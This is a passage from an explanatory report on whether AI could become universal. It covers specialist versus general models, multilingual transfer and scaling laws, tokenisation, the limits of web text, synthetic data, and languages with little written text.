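The paper argues for specialisation because a model that learns many unrelated tasks has to divide its limited parameters and computing power among them. The model can also suffer from "negative transfer", in which training on one task makes it worse at another because the tasks require conflicting changes to the same parameters. AlphaFold predicts protein structures so well because its developers designed the system and its training for that one purpose. The paper argues that an AI that had to both predict protein structures and fold laundry would be unlikely to beat a specialist at either.

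The paper also appeals to the no-free-lunch theorem, and argues that if a system spread finite energy over infinitely many tasks, it would have none for each one. This is a good reason not to aim for every computable task, but a much weaker reason not to aim for human work, because the tasks people do are varied but finite in number and have a lot in common.

The evidence on narrower tasks is mixed. Some small translation models match a much larger general one, but GPT-3 beat systems fine-tuned for a set of trivia questions. Cost also matters. A company will build a specialized system for protein structures because thousands of laboratories want one, but few companies would build one for a dialect with 2,000 speakers or a form that one town council uses. Rare tasks like these make up much of the gap between broad competence and universality, and a general system may be the only affordable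 way to do them.

The proposal is more compatible with universality than it sounds. Suppose a system could learn plumbing in an hour and a new language in a day, and do both better than people. It would meet the paper's definition, and most people would probably call it universal.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed another alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each with a limited task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could eventually do anything a general intelligence could. He thought these "comprehensive AI services" would be safer than a single agent pursuing its own long-term goals, because people could inspect and limit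 each part.

Developments since then have only partly followed his description. Companies do connect AI to many separate services, but a very general model usually selects which ones to use, and companies increasingly let it work as an agent for long periods.

### A general model with specialised tools

Whether such a combination counts as one universal system depends on how it handles new tasks. A user who asks a chatbot about a protein doesn't care whether the model works out the structure itself or sends the sequence to AlphaFold. If the system chooses the right tool and returns a good answer, it is reasonable to count the model and its tools as one system, just as we credit an accountant with work done on a spreadsheet.

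Even a single model may contain specialists. Many large models process each token with only some of their parameters, and which ones they use depends on the input. Goldfeder and colleagues describe this as specialisation within a model that only seems general, but accept that it might let one system match a specialist. The boundary between a model and a collection of models is therefore partly a matter of engineering convenience.

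A collection of specialist systems is not universal, however large, if people have to build another specialist for each unfamiliar task. It would become universal if a general model could build the missing tool itself, by writing a program or training a small model, quickly enough to be useful.

The general model also has to detect when a tool has failed. Suppose the clinic manager in Nairobi asks for her vaccination notice in a language that the chatbot handles poorly, and the chatbot passes the text to a specialised translator. If the translator gets the dose wrong, the chatbot may miss the error, so someone who speaks the language will still have to read the notice before it goes on the wall.

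## Does learning many languages help or hurt a single model?

A system that covers nearly all of the world's 7,000 languages could in principle use a separate model for each. Developers prefer to train a single model, partly because few languages have enough text to train a good model on their own. The languages then share the same parameters, so adding a language can improve or worsen the model's performance on the others.

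### A common base beneath languages

In his 1949 memorandum on machine translation, Warren Weaver compared speakers of different languages to people in tall, closed towers who shout to each other across the gaps. The towers share a foundation, and anyone who goes down to it can talk easily with everybody else there. Weaver suggested that a translator might do better to go down from one language to whatever all languages have in common, and then come up in another. He couldn't build such a translator because nobody knew how to write down what languages have in common.

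In 2017, Google researchers trained one network on several language pairs at once, putting a marker in front of each sentence to indicate the target language. A network trained to translate Portuguese into English and English into Spanish could then translate Portuguese directly into Spanish, although its training contained no examples of that pair. The translations were worse than those made in two steps through English, but the results suggested that the network had learned to represent sentences with the same meaning in a similar way across languages.

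Researchers can now look for this overlap inside a model. Each layer of the model represents the text as long lists of numbers, which researchers can analyse to find "features", patterns that become active when the text involves a particular concept. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in different languages, including French and Chinese. The same features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time. They activated a concept of largeness, which the model then turned into a word in the language of the question.

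The researchers tested this by replacing the model's features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt. The model then answered French prompts with a French synonym and Chinese prompts with a Chinese one. This is stronger evidence than overlap alone, because it shows that the shared features help produce the answer. *The Same but Different*, a case study of English and Chinese, found evidence that models also use the same internal circuit for grammatical processes that the two languages share.

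Larger models seem to share more of their features between languages. Anthropic found that the proportion of shared features in Claude 3.5 Haiku was more than twice that in a smaller model. This is encouraging for a universal system because a model that learns a fact from English text can then use it in a language where nobody has written it down. But these experiments used short prompts in languages with a lot of text, and the method captures only part of what the model computes.

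### Whether the common base is English

The overlap would be less impressive if models translated everything into English, which makes up most of their training text. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested this by training small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. They scored each feature from 0 (active in only one language) to 1 (active equally often in all five). In models with 12 layers, the scores were fairly low in the early layers, rose sharply in the middle and fell again towards the end, whatever the share of English. A model trained without English, on equal amounts of the other four languages, had the same pattern.

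Shared representations therefore don't depend on English, but a model trained mostly on English may still favour it. A common test feeds the numbers from a middle layer directly into the part of the model that normally chooses the output. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applied this test to models translating between languages other than English. Llama 2, a 2023 model trained mostly on English, often gave the English word a fairly high probability. The effect was weaker in Aya-23 and weaker still in Apertus, which are both more multilingual.

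The result also depended on the test. On other prompts, Bayazit and colleagues used a second method that compares the numbers in a middle layer with those typical of each language. It detected much less English than the first method did on the same prompts. The two methods measure different things, because a middle layer can contain enough information to produce an English word without otherwise resembling English text. The popular claim that language models "think in English" is therefore too simple, though English does have some advantages. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, the shared features had stronger direct links to English words than to words in other languages.

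Sharing doesn't make a model equally good in every language. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on mathematical problems in 11 languages. The models often arrived at the right answer before they finished writing out the steps, which suggests that some of the reasoning happens internally. This internal reasoning developed in much the same way in every language and broadly resembled the English version, but it was weaker in languages with little text. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that a model may do worse in some languages partly because it is bad at expressing an answer it has already found. When their models succeeded in English but failed on the same question in another language, part of the problem was that the features in the last layers, which turn a concept into words, were only weakly active.

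### Transfer between pairs of languages

Cross-lingual transfer is the improvement in one language that comes from training on another. The "curse of multilinguality" is the loss of quality per language when a model of fixed size learns more languages. *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure* (Bafna, Verma and colleagues, 2026) summarises the usual pattern in earlier work. As developers add languages, the model at first improves in those with little text, but usually gets worse in those with plenty. If they keep adding languages, it eventually gets worse in all of them.

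*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public study of both effects. It reports 774 training runs with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. The web text used for training covered more than 400 languages, and the tests covered 48. Some models learned one language, some learned two, and others learned mixtures of up to 50 languages or the whole collection.

To measure transfer, they compared a model trained on one language with a model trained on an equal mix of that language and a second one:

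transfer score = (2d − b) / d

In this formula, d is the number of tokens the one-language model trained on, which was 42 billion, and b is the number the two-language model needed, in both languages together, to predict text in the first language equally well. Half of the two-language model's tokens are in the other language, so if that language makes no difference, b is 84 billion and the score is zero. The score is 0.5 if the two-language model needs only 63 billion tokens, and −0.5 if it needs 105 billion.

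The study gives scores for 1,444 language combinations in a 38-by-38 grid. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main results, followed by French with 16 and Spanish with 13. In a shorter account of the project, Longpre and Ebrahimi (2026) note that Norwegian benefits most from Swedish and German, Malay from Indonesian, and Arabic from Hebrew. French and Spanish help each other about equally, but the effects between Chinese and Persian differ greatly by direction.

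Sharing a script or a language family predicts better transfer, and script is the stronger predictor. Language pairs with the same script averaged a transfer score of −0.23, compared with −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. Longpre and colleagues think this is because languages with the same script can share tokens. For example, a model can use the same token for "nation" in English and French, but not for its Russian equivalent.

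Both averages are negative, so the languages in a typical pair interfere with each other more than they help. A score of −0.23 means that the two-language model needed about 94 billion tokens instead of 84 billion, or 12% more text in the language being tested. That is a modest increase for a language with plenty of text. The comparison is unrealistic for most languages, because they don't have 42 billion tokens of text. Even Hindi had only 7.9 billion in the study's collection.

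Most of the scores are also estimates. Longpre and colleagues measured fewer than 100 pairs directly. For the rest, they trained a multilingual model further on one language, recorded how its performance in the others changed, and used a statistical model to predict the score. These predictions explained about 85% of the variation in the measured pairs they were checked against. The scores come from models with 2 billion parameters, and interference was weaker in larger models.

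In a comparison more relevant to languages with less text, Longpre and colleagues took 2-billion-parameter models that had already learned many languages and trained them further on just one. They compared these with models trained on the same language from scratch. The multilingual start gave better results until the models had trained on between 144 and 283 billion tokens of the language, depending on which it was. Even Chinese had only 125 billion tokens in the collection, so for nearly every language a developer would run out of new text before training from scratch became the better choice. This comparison leaves out the cost of training the multilingual model, but a developer can train it once and reuse it for every language.

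The study also estimated how much text in other languages is worth. Leaving aside the effect of repeating text, it counts the training data for a language as:

effective data = D + τ₁D₁ + τ₂D₂ + τ₃D₃ + τₒDₒ

Here D is the amount of text in the language itself. D₁, D₂ and D₃ are the amounts in the three languages that appear most often alongside it, and Dₒ is everything else. Each τ is the value of one token of the corresponding text relative to a token in the language itself. If τ₁ were 0.2, five tokens of Spanish would be worth one of Catalan.

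*Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models* had earlier proposed that performance in a language family depends only on that family's share of the training data. When Longpre and colleagues fitted that law to their multilingual models, it explained 67% of the variation in runs they had held back for testing. Their own law explained 98% when it included text in other languages, and only 70% when it didn't. Other languages clearly affect performance, even if the effect of any one language is often small or negative.

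### What doubling the number of languages requires

A developer who wants to add many languages needs to know how much larger the model has to be. For this, Longpre and colleagues fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and its training data:

L = L∞ + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D^β

L is the average penalty for wrong guesses in one language, and L∞ is the part of it that no model could remove. K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens in each language. The first fraction is the error from the model being too small, and the second is the error from having too little text. A, B, α and β are positive constants estimated from the training runs.

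The exponents φ and ψ describe how two sources of error change as K grows. The best fit gave a positive φ (0.11), which means each new language increases the error from limited model size, an effect called the curse of multilinguality. The fit also gave a negative ψ (−0.04), so each new language slightly reduces the error from limited text, which is cross-lingual transfer.

Suppose a developer doubles the number of languages and wants the model to perform as well in each language as before. The first fraction grows by a factor of 2^0.11, or about 8%. Adding parameters gives diminishing returns, so cancelling that 8% takes 18% more parameters. The second fraction shrinks by about 3%, which allows the developer to use 17% less text in each language. With twice as many languages and 83% as much text in each, the total text rises by a factor of 2 × 0.83 = 1.66. Training compute is roughly proportional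 to parameters times tokens, so it rises by a factor of 1.18 × 1.66 = 1.96.

| Increase in languages | Parameters | Text per language | Total text | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.18 times | 0.83 times | 1.66 times | 1.96 times |
| 4 times | 1.4 times | 0.68 times | 2.74 times | 3.8 times |
| 140 times (50 to 7,000) | 3.3 times | 0.27 times | 37 times | 120 times |

The curse is therefore mild. Doubling the number of languages requires slightly less than twice as much computing, and most of the increase comes from the extra text rather than the larger model. The last row is only a rough guide because it applies the formula far outside the range of the experiments. But if global AI computing capacity keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow 120-fold in about four years. Computing power is unlikely to be the main obstacle to covering thousands of languages.

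Finding enough text is a much bigger problem. The formula assumes that every language contributes the same amount, and the experiments behind it used at most 50 languages. If each of those 50 had 10 billion tokens, the last row would require 2.7 billion tokens in each of 7,000 languages. Swahili, a major language of East Africa, had 770 million tokens in the study's collection, and most languages have far less.

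These numbers also may not hold for the largest commercial models. The biggest model in the study had less than a twentieth as many parameters as GPT-3, and interference weakened as models grew, so a very large model may have less interference than the formula predicts. The study measured how well models predict text after pretraining. A small loss of accuracy there might not affect a translated letter but could ruin a long piece of reasoning, and later training could narrow or widen the gap between languages.

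### How much room the languages need

A proof from August 2026 suggests that a model has plenty of one kind of space for many languages. This is the space in its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words or texts. Bafna and colleagues asked how long these lists must be to represent L languages perfectly. They required every language to have the same pattern of similarities between concepts, so that if "dog" is closer to "cat" than to "bark", the same is true of the German words. They also required each word to be closer to its translations than to any word with a different meaning, and all words to remain distinguishable.

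They proved that the necessary length grows only with the logarithm of L. Their construction follows the list of numbers for a concept with a second, short list that identifies the language. In the simplest version, the similarity between two words is the average of the similarity between their meanings and the similarity between their language labels. For example, if "dog" and "cat" have a similarity of 0.8 in meaning, and the labels for English and German have a similarity of 0.9, then the English word "dog" and the German word for "cat" have a similarity of 0.85.

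| Pair of words | Meaning | Language label | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog, Hund (German for "dog") | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| dog, cat | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| dog, Katze (German for "cat") | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.85 |

"Dog" is closest to its translation, as required. Within one language, the label adds the same amount to every comparison, so the order of similarities doesn't change. Each new language only needs a label that is different enough from the others, and the number of such labels grows exponentially with the length of the label. Bafna and colleagues proved that 30 extra numbers are enough for 7,000 languages. The 8-billion-parameter model in *ATLAS* used lists of 3,584 numbers, so adding 30 would make each list less than 1% longer.

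The proof shows that a good arrangement exists, but not that training will find it. It covers only the arrangement of meanings, but a model also needs parameters for each language's vocabulary, spelling and grammar. Bafna and colleagues also assume that all languages express the same set of concepts, which is not quite true. Chinese, for example, has separate everyday words for an older and a younger brother.

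They also trained small models on 10 to 100 languages under eight sets of conditions. In four, quality consistently fell as languages were added. In the other four, at least one measure of quality stayed stable or improved, generally because the languages tested kept plenty of training text. Part of the "curse of multilinguality" is therefore probably a shortage of text per language. That shortage can't be the whole explanation, because Longpre and colleagues accounted for the amount of text per language and still found that more languages required a larger model.

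### Adding experts instead of enlarging the whole model

Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so adding more sub-networks, or experts, takes more memory but barely changes the computation per token. Size matters more when a model has many languages to learn, so this design could be especially useful for multilingual models.

Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, tested this with 64 combinations of model size, number of experts and number of languages. They compared models trained on 12 languages with models trained on 200, keeping the amount of text in each of the original 12 the same. The extra languages raised the average penalty on the original 12 by 0.080 in ordinary models, 0.032 in models with 16 experts and 0.014 in models with 32 experts, a reduction of 83% compared with ordinary models. When they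 repeated the comparison at one model size with different random starting points, the reduction ranged from 66% to 84%.

The average hides large differences between languages. Dag and colleagues started with a model trained on 50 languages and expanded it to 200. With 1.92 times as much computing, the larger model matched the old average on the original 50 languages but was worse in 32 of them, so matching the average would not be enough for the strong version of universal AI. A configuration with 2.32 times the original computing was at least as good as the original model in all 50.

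The study also shows that extrapolating from small models is risky. Most of its models used fewer than 600 million parameters per token. Dag and colleagues then trained a larger one, which used 1.15 billion parameters per token and stored 21 billion in total. Their formula's predictions for this model were typically off by 0.17, about twice the total penalty for going from 12 to 200 languages in an ordinary model. Many of the languages had so little text that the model was trained on the same text repeatedly, and a version of the formula that didn't account for this was even less accurate.

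### How tokens favour some languages

A multilingual model normally uses one vocabulary of tokens for all its languages. The vocabulary in *ATLAS* had 64,000 entries for more than 400 languages. Developers usually build the vocabulary with a program that finds frequent strings of characters in a sample of text. If most of the sample is English, common English words get their own tokens, while words in other languages are split into several.

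The Arabic word for "peace", *salaam*, has four letters in Arabic script, and computers store each letter as two bytes. If the vocabulary contains no larger piece of the word, a model that falls back on single bytes needs eight tokens for it. The English word "peace" usually needs one. Models with large modern vocabularies need far fewer than eight tokens for a word as common as *salaam*, but they still split rarer words into smaller pieces.

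Users pay for this, because AI companies usually charge developers by the token. If a clinic's notice takes 300 tokens in English and 900 in another language, the second version costs three times as much to process. It also takes longer to generate and leaves less room in the prompt for anything else.

Splitting words can also make a model's answers worse. Harrasse and colleagues built their vocabulary from equal amounts of text in five languages, but it still often split Arabic words into fragments. Much of the processing in the first three of their models' 12 layers went into putting those words back together before later layers could process the meaning. This partly explained why the models did worse in Arabic. Brown and colleagues had suspected a similar cause when GPT-3 translated badly into Romanian.

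Giving more of the vocabulary to other languages makes models less efficient in English. Longpre and colleagues found that even models trained only on English needed more computing to reach the same quality when they used the multilingual vocabulary. A larger vocabulary would reduce this problem but takes more parameters. Developers could avoid a vocabulary by having models process single bytes, but the input would then be several times longer for English and longer still for Arabic.

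## Is there enough text on the web?

Adding languages to a model takes fairly little computing, but it requires text in those languages. Developers take most of their text from the public web, which contains trillions of tokens of English and very little in most of the world's languages. Even English text may run short, because training sets have grown much faster than the supply of human-written text.

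### From web pages to training data

Common Crawl, a non-profit founded in 2007, regularly copies a large sample of the web and lets anyone download it. Its collection has more than 300 billion pages, and many public training sets start from it. The October 2026 archive contains 2.16 billion pages and takes up 371 tebibytes, though most of that is code that controls how the pages look and behave.

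Developers throw away most of what they download. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) describe in *FineWeb2* how they prepared text in more than 1,000 languages. Their software skips adult sites, extracts the readable text from each page and guesses its language. It then looks for near-copies, which are pages that share many five-word sequences, and keeps one from each group. Finally, it removes pages that look like junk, such as those that repeat the same words too often.

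These steps work less well in small languages. If the program that identifies languages has no label for one, it discards the text or files it under another language. Common Crawl's own program recognises only 160 languages, according to Vaughan, an engineer there, so Penedo and colleagues used one that covers 1,880. It often gave Swahili pages low confidence scores. The best Swahili models came from keeping only the pages with higher scores, which meant discarding almost 65% of the Swahili pages.

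*HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes what is probably the largest public multilingual text collection, with about 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages, built from 7.2 petabytes of web archives. Companies' private datasets are similar in size or larger. Epoch AI reports that the largest models train on tens of trillions of words, and that language datasets have grown 3.7-fold a year.

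| Language | Tokens in HPLT 3.0 | Tokens in FineWeb and FineWeb2 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 16 trillion | 17 trillion |
| Spanish | 658 billion | 329 billion |
| Finnish | 73 billion | 48 billion |
| Catalan | 22 billion | 12 billion |
| Basque | 3.2 billion | 1.5 billion |

The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how much text it has. Swahili has many times more speakers than Finnish, which has only about five million, but the *ATLAS* collection showed that Swahili has far less text.

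Estimates of the web's language mix depend on what people count. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, from August 2026, puts English at nearly half of web addresses. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts it at 49.5% of websites that month, followed by Spanish at 6.0%. OBDILCI, a group that studies languages online, estimates that English makes up only 20% of web pages and Chinese 19%. But *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) puts Chinese at just 1.3% of web content. These estimates are too far apart for anyone to be very confident about the mix across the whole web. Training sets are easier to measure, and English makes up 55% of the tokens in HPLT 3.0.

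### Bibles, wrong labels and machine translation

Token counts overstate how much useful text small languages have. In up to 25 of the HPLT 3.0 languages, many of them African, more than half of the documents come from websites about the Bible. A model could learn a lot of grammar from these documents, but not how people discuss a bank loan or a broken pump.

Oepen and colleagues also asked fluent speakers to check random samples in 23 languages. Between 66% and 75% of the "Bosnian" documents were in the wrong language, mostly Serbian, which is very similar to Bosnian. Between 19% and 31% of the "Asturian" documents were also in the wrong language, often Spanish.

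Some of the text is machine-translated, which is a particular problem for languages that machines translate badly, because a new model may learn an old one's mistakes. The speakers marked text as "unnatural" if it was very obvious machine translation, a list of search keywords or mostly boilerplate. That category covered 0–5% of the Yoruba documents and 24–30% of the Czech ones. These figures don't measure how much of the text is machine-translated, because they include other kinds of bad text and leave out any translation good enough to pass unnoticed. They also depend on the reader. One Czech speaker marked 34% of documents as unnatural and another marked 1%.

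### A language with 0.01% of the text

A language that made up 0.01% of a 15-trillion-token training set would have 1.5 billion tokens, which is how much Basque text the FineWeb collections contain.

A standard scaling law, usually called Chinchilla after a model that DeepMind built to test it, gives a rough idea of how much a model needs. It is the law from the previous section without the terms for the number of languages:

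L = L∞ + A / N^α + B / D^β

For a fixed amount of computing, training on about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest penalty. With 1.5 billion training tokens, the best size is therefore about 75 million parameters, a twentieth the size of GPT-2.

| Size of model | Tokens it needs | Compared with 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters (GPT-2) | 30 billion | 20 times |
| 8 billion parameters | 160 billion | 107 times |
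| 175 billion parameters (GPT-3) | 3.5 trillion | 2,333 times |

This calculation is for a model that learns only one language. A multilingual model can use what it learns from one language in another, as *ATLAS* found, so it needs much less text in each. The rule also gives the amount of text that makes the best use of computing power, and a model can learn from less if developers accept wasting some of that power. But the gap is so large that developers would still need to get much more out of the text they have.

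### How much human text exists

The first version of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) predicted that AI companies would use up all high-quality text by 2024. Epoch AI's researchers revised their estimate in June 2024.

The revision starts with Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes:

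250 billion × 7,000 / 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

All three numbers are uncertain. When Villalobos and colleagues allowed for this, their median estimate was 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% confidence interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They judged that only 10–40% of the text left after removing copies was good enough to train on. Training on the same text several times could partly make up for this, with the same effect as having three to five times as much text.

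Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the final stock of text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model more than 80 times the size of GPT-3. They gave an 80% chance that companies would begin using the entire stock between 2026 and 2032. They projected 2028 if companies train models of the most economical size. However, companies often prefer to train a smaller model on more text, because it is cheaper to run. With five times as much text per parameter as the economical ratio, the stock would be fully used by 2027, and with a hundred times as much, by 2025.

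The 2022 forecast was wrong for two reasons. Researchers later found that carefully filtered web pages could be better training material than collections of books and papers, which made the stock of good text five times larger. They also found that models could learn from the same text more than once. Similar discoveries about methods could postpone the limit again.

### Where the supply stands in 2026

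Elon Musk was almost certainly exaggerating when he said in January 2025 that AI companies had used up "basically the cumulative sum of human knowledge" the year before (TRT World, *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'*). The largest training sets in 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens. At the 2.4-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI calculated in its revision, they would have about 90 trillion now and reach 300 trillion in 2028. At the 3.7-fold growth it gives elsewhere, they would reach that size early in 2027. The leading companies don't publish the sizes of their training sets, so outsiders can't tell which rate is closer to the truth.

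Growth in pretraining slowed for a time, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes this to a chip shortage and the discovery of cheaper ways to improve models. Researchers are nevertheless preparing for a shortage of text. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) say in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* that the field is "entering a new data-constrained regime", in which computing power grows faster than the supply of good text.

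The text is also becoming harder to obtain. About 79% of large news sites now block AI companies' crawlers, according to Exame's *Quanto custa treinar uma IA?* (2026). Companies pay for access instead, and Reddit earns about $60 million a year this way. Few companies would pay much for a newspaper in a small language such as Basque, but governments may pay instead. Stan reports that China plans to build national datasets by 2028.

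Companies are close enough to running out of English text on the web that it affects how they train models, but this hasn't stopped progress. Developers ran out of text in languages like Basque years ago.

### Training on the same text again

The easiest way to get more from a small supply of text is to train on it several times. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models to test this in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). One model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained four times on the same 44 billion tokens. Its final loss, a measure of prediction error, was only 0.5% higher than that of a model trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

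Further passes helped less. Muennighoff and colleagues described the decline with a formula for the amount of new text that would be equally useful:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R / R*))

Here U is the amount of different text, R is the number of extra passes after the first, and R* is a constant that they estimated at about 15. For the language with 1.5 billion tokens, the formula gives:

| Passes through the text | Equivalent in new text |
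|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 billion tokens |
| 4 | 5.6 billion |
| 16 | 16 billion |
| 100 | 24 billion |

The total cannot exceed 16 times the original amount, or 24 billion tokens, which is still less than the 30 billion that a model of GPT-2's size would need.

Newer experiments suggest that even this is too optimistic. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) directly compared training on repeated text with training on new text. On the second pass, a token was worth 87–102% as much as a new one. The average value of all the repeated tokens fell to half that of new ones after four or five passes in models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes in models trained on 300 tokens per parameter.

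Too much repetition also made models worse, which cannot happen under the older formula. About a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check ended with a higher penalty than a single pass through the same text. This is called overfitting: the model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. Larger models overfit after fewer passes. With one billion tokens of text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to four for one with 2 billion. This is a problem for training very large models on small languages, although the largest models in these experiments were very small by current standards. A multilingual model would also repeat only part of its text. Chai and Xiong tested this and found a similar but not identical pattern.

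Better training can recover some of the loss. Baron and colleagues worked with 100 million tokens, less than a tenth of the Basque in FineWeb2. With an earlier method, the penalty fell to 3.35 and then rose as they added computing power. They then adjusted the training settings for each size of model and averaged the predictions of several models trained separately on the same text. This brought the penalty below 3.20 with ten times as much computing power, and adding more kept lowering it. Running several models takes a lot of computing power, but *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) also tests training one smaller model to imitate the group.

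These gains are useful because computing is easier to buy than text, but they don't make up for a hundredfold shortage of text. A penalty 0.15 lower means the model gives the correct next token a probability about 16% higher on average.

### Text written by AI

Developers can also have models write new training text. The best-known objection is "model collapse", which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a model on human data, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. Rare cases disappeared first. Within a few generations, the models no longer reflected the original data and were producing nonsense, as recounted in *더 배울 것 없는 AI, 인간 필요 없어질까*, an article in the South Korean newspaper 아시아경제.

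When a model is trained only on an earlier model's output, rare forms of language can disappear. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 uses an old form of a verb, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly generates 1,000 sentences to train its successor. The chance that none of them contains the old form is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. If that happens, the successor can't learn the form or pass it on. Each generation runs the same risk, and nothing brings a lost form back. A small language would be especially vulnerable, because more of its words and constructions are rare in the available text.

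Critics reply that developers don't train models this way. The worst collapse occurs when each generation's output replaces the human text. If developers keep the human text and add to it, the old verb form is still there for every new model to learn. They can also filter what models write, or have a model rephrase human pages instead of writing new ones. Experiments with rephrased pages have found no decline, while textbooks written by models have made new models worse when they made up too much of the training text. Microsoft's Phi-4, a fairly small model from 2024, got about 40% of its training text from other models and still beat GPT-4o on tests of science and mathematics.

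The web provides a rough test of whether AI text makes models collapse. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detector on English pages for the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* In July 2026, 10% of all pages showed significant signs of AI authorship, as did more than a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. The second figure is less certain, because Pew could find dates for only 10–15% of pages and these were not a random sample. Models have improved a great deal while AI text has spread, so AI text clearly hasn't caused a general collapse. It could still be making the web a worse source of unusual writing.

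The critics are more convincing about English, where there is plenty of human text to keep. Artificial text is much less promising for adding new knowledge of a small language, because a model can't write examples of an idiom it hasn't learned. Oepen and colleagues are translating good English documents into languages with little text. Translation can supply facts and vocabulary, but it also copies the translator's mistakes.

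### Pictures, video and problems with checkable answers

The web also holds images and video. Villalobos and colleagues count an image, or one second of video, as about 30 tokens. By that measure, the web has the equivalent of 300 trillion tokens in images and 1,350 trillion in video, or about 1.4 million years of footage. Together, they come to more than three times the web's raw text.

The conversion measures how much there is to process, but not how much a model would learn from it. An hour of traffic footage comes to 108,000 tokens, about as many as a novel. It contains almost nothing about tax law, though it may contain more than the novel about how cars brake on a wet road. Video is therefore most valuable for physical skills. Recorded speech, including the sound in videos, could also help with languages that people speak much more than they write, if recordings of them exist.

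Reinforcement learning also reduces the need for text, because a model can practise on problems with checkable answers even if nobody has written out the solutions. The limit is then the supply of good problems, which software can generate. This training has worked very well, as AI's recent mathematical proofs show.

Training on problems that a program can check doesn't help much with learning a language, because no program can reliably check whether a condolence letter in Yoruba sounds natural. People could grade the letters, but that would be slow and expensive. A model might still reason better in Yoruba after practising mathematics in English, because it uses many of the same internal features for different languages, but it would be no better at writing the letter.

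### What a child hears and what a model reads

People learn to speak from far less language than any of these methods use. A child who hears 15,000 words a day will have heard about 55 million by the age of ten. A training set of 15 trillion tokens contains about 12 trillion English words, or 220,000 times as many.

The comparison partly supports LeCun's view that language models are missing something. It shows that a learner can master a language from tens of millions of words, so current methods must lack a way to learn more from each word.

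It doesn't prove LeCun's view that the missing ingredient is a model of the physical world. Evolution gives newborns a head start, as Karpathy pointed out, and a child can see what people are talking about and ask questions. The child also ends up knowing much less than the model. No ten-year-old can draft a contract or explain organic chemistry in fifty languages, and a large part of those 12 trillion words goes to that kind of knowledge. A fairer comparison would count only the text a model needs to become fluent in one language.

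The gap also doesn't show that current methods will fail, since inefficiency matters mainly where text is scarce. The same figures give some reason for optimism even about mid-sized languages. The 1.5 billion tokens in the earlier example contain about 1.2 billion words if each word takes as many tokens as in English. That is 22 times what the child has heard by the age of ten, or 11 times if each word takes twice as many tokens. A method only a tenth as efficient as a child would have enough text to learn Basque, and researchers have until 2050 or later to find one. But many of the world's languages have less writing online than a child hears in a year, so even a machine that learned as efficiently as a child would need speech or the help of speakers.

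## Can AI learn languages with little or no written text?

Basque has enough text online for developers to train a model by repeating that text and adding Spanish text. Most of the world's languages have far less, and some have none. To teach a model these languages, developers use Bible translations, recorded speech, dictionaries, grammar books and paid translators.

### Written, signed and endangered languages

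ISO 639-3, the standard catalogue of languages, has more than 7,000 codes. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) counts about 150 signed languages among them. Nobody knows exactly how many of the others have a writing system. ScriptSource, a database of scripts, lists 2,586 languages for which it has too little information, some of which may well be written. The distinction between written and unwritten languages is also unclear, because many people who speak a language perfectly are uncomfortable writing it.

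*Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that slightly less than half of the world's people have one of the 20 largest languages as their mother tongue, and that 88% speak one of the 200 most used languages as a first or second language. The remaining 12%, about a billion people, speak none of those 200.

Many small languages are endangered. According to Alastruey and colleagues, parents and grandparents no longer reliably pass on the vast majority of languages that lack good technology. Older people speak the language fluently alongside an official language such as Spanish. Younger people have often moved to a city and know the official language and perhaps English, but are less fluent in their grandparents' language. It is therefore hard to find anyone who can translate directly between a small language and English.

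### Understanding a language and writing in it

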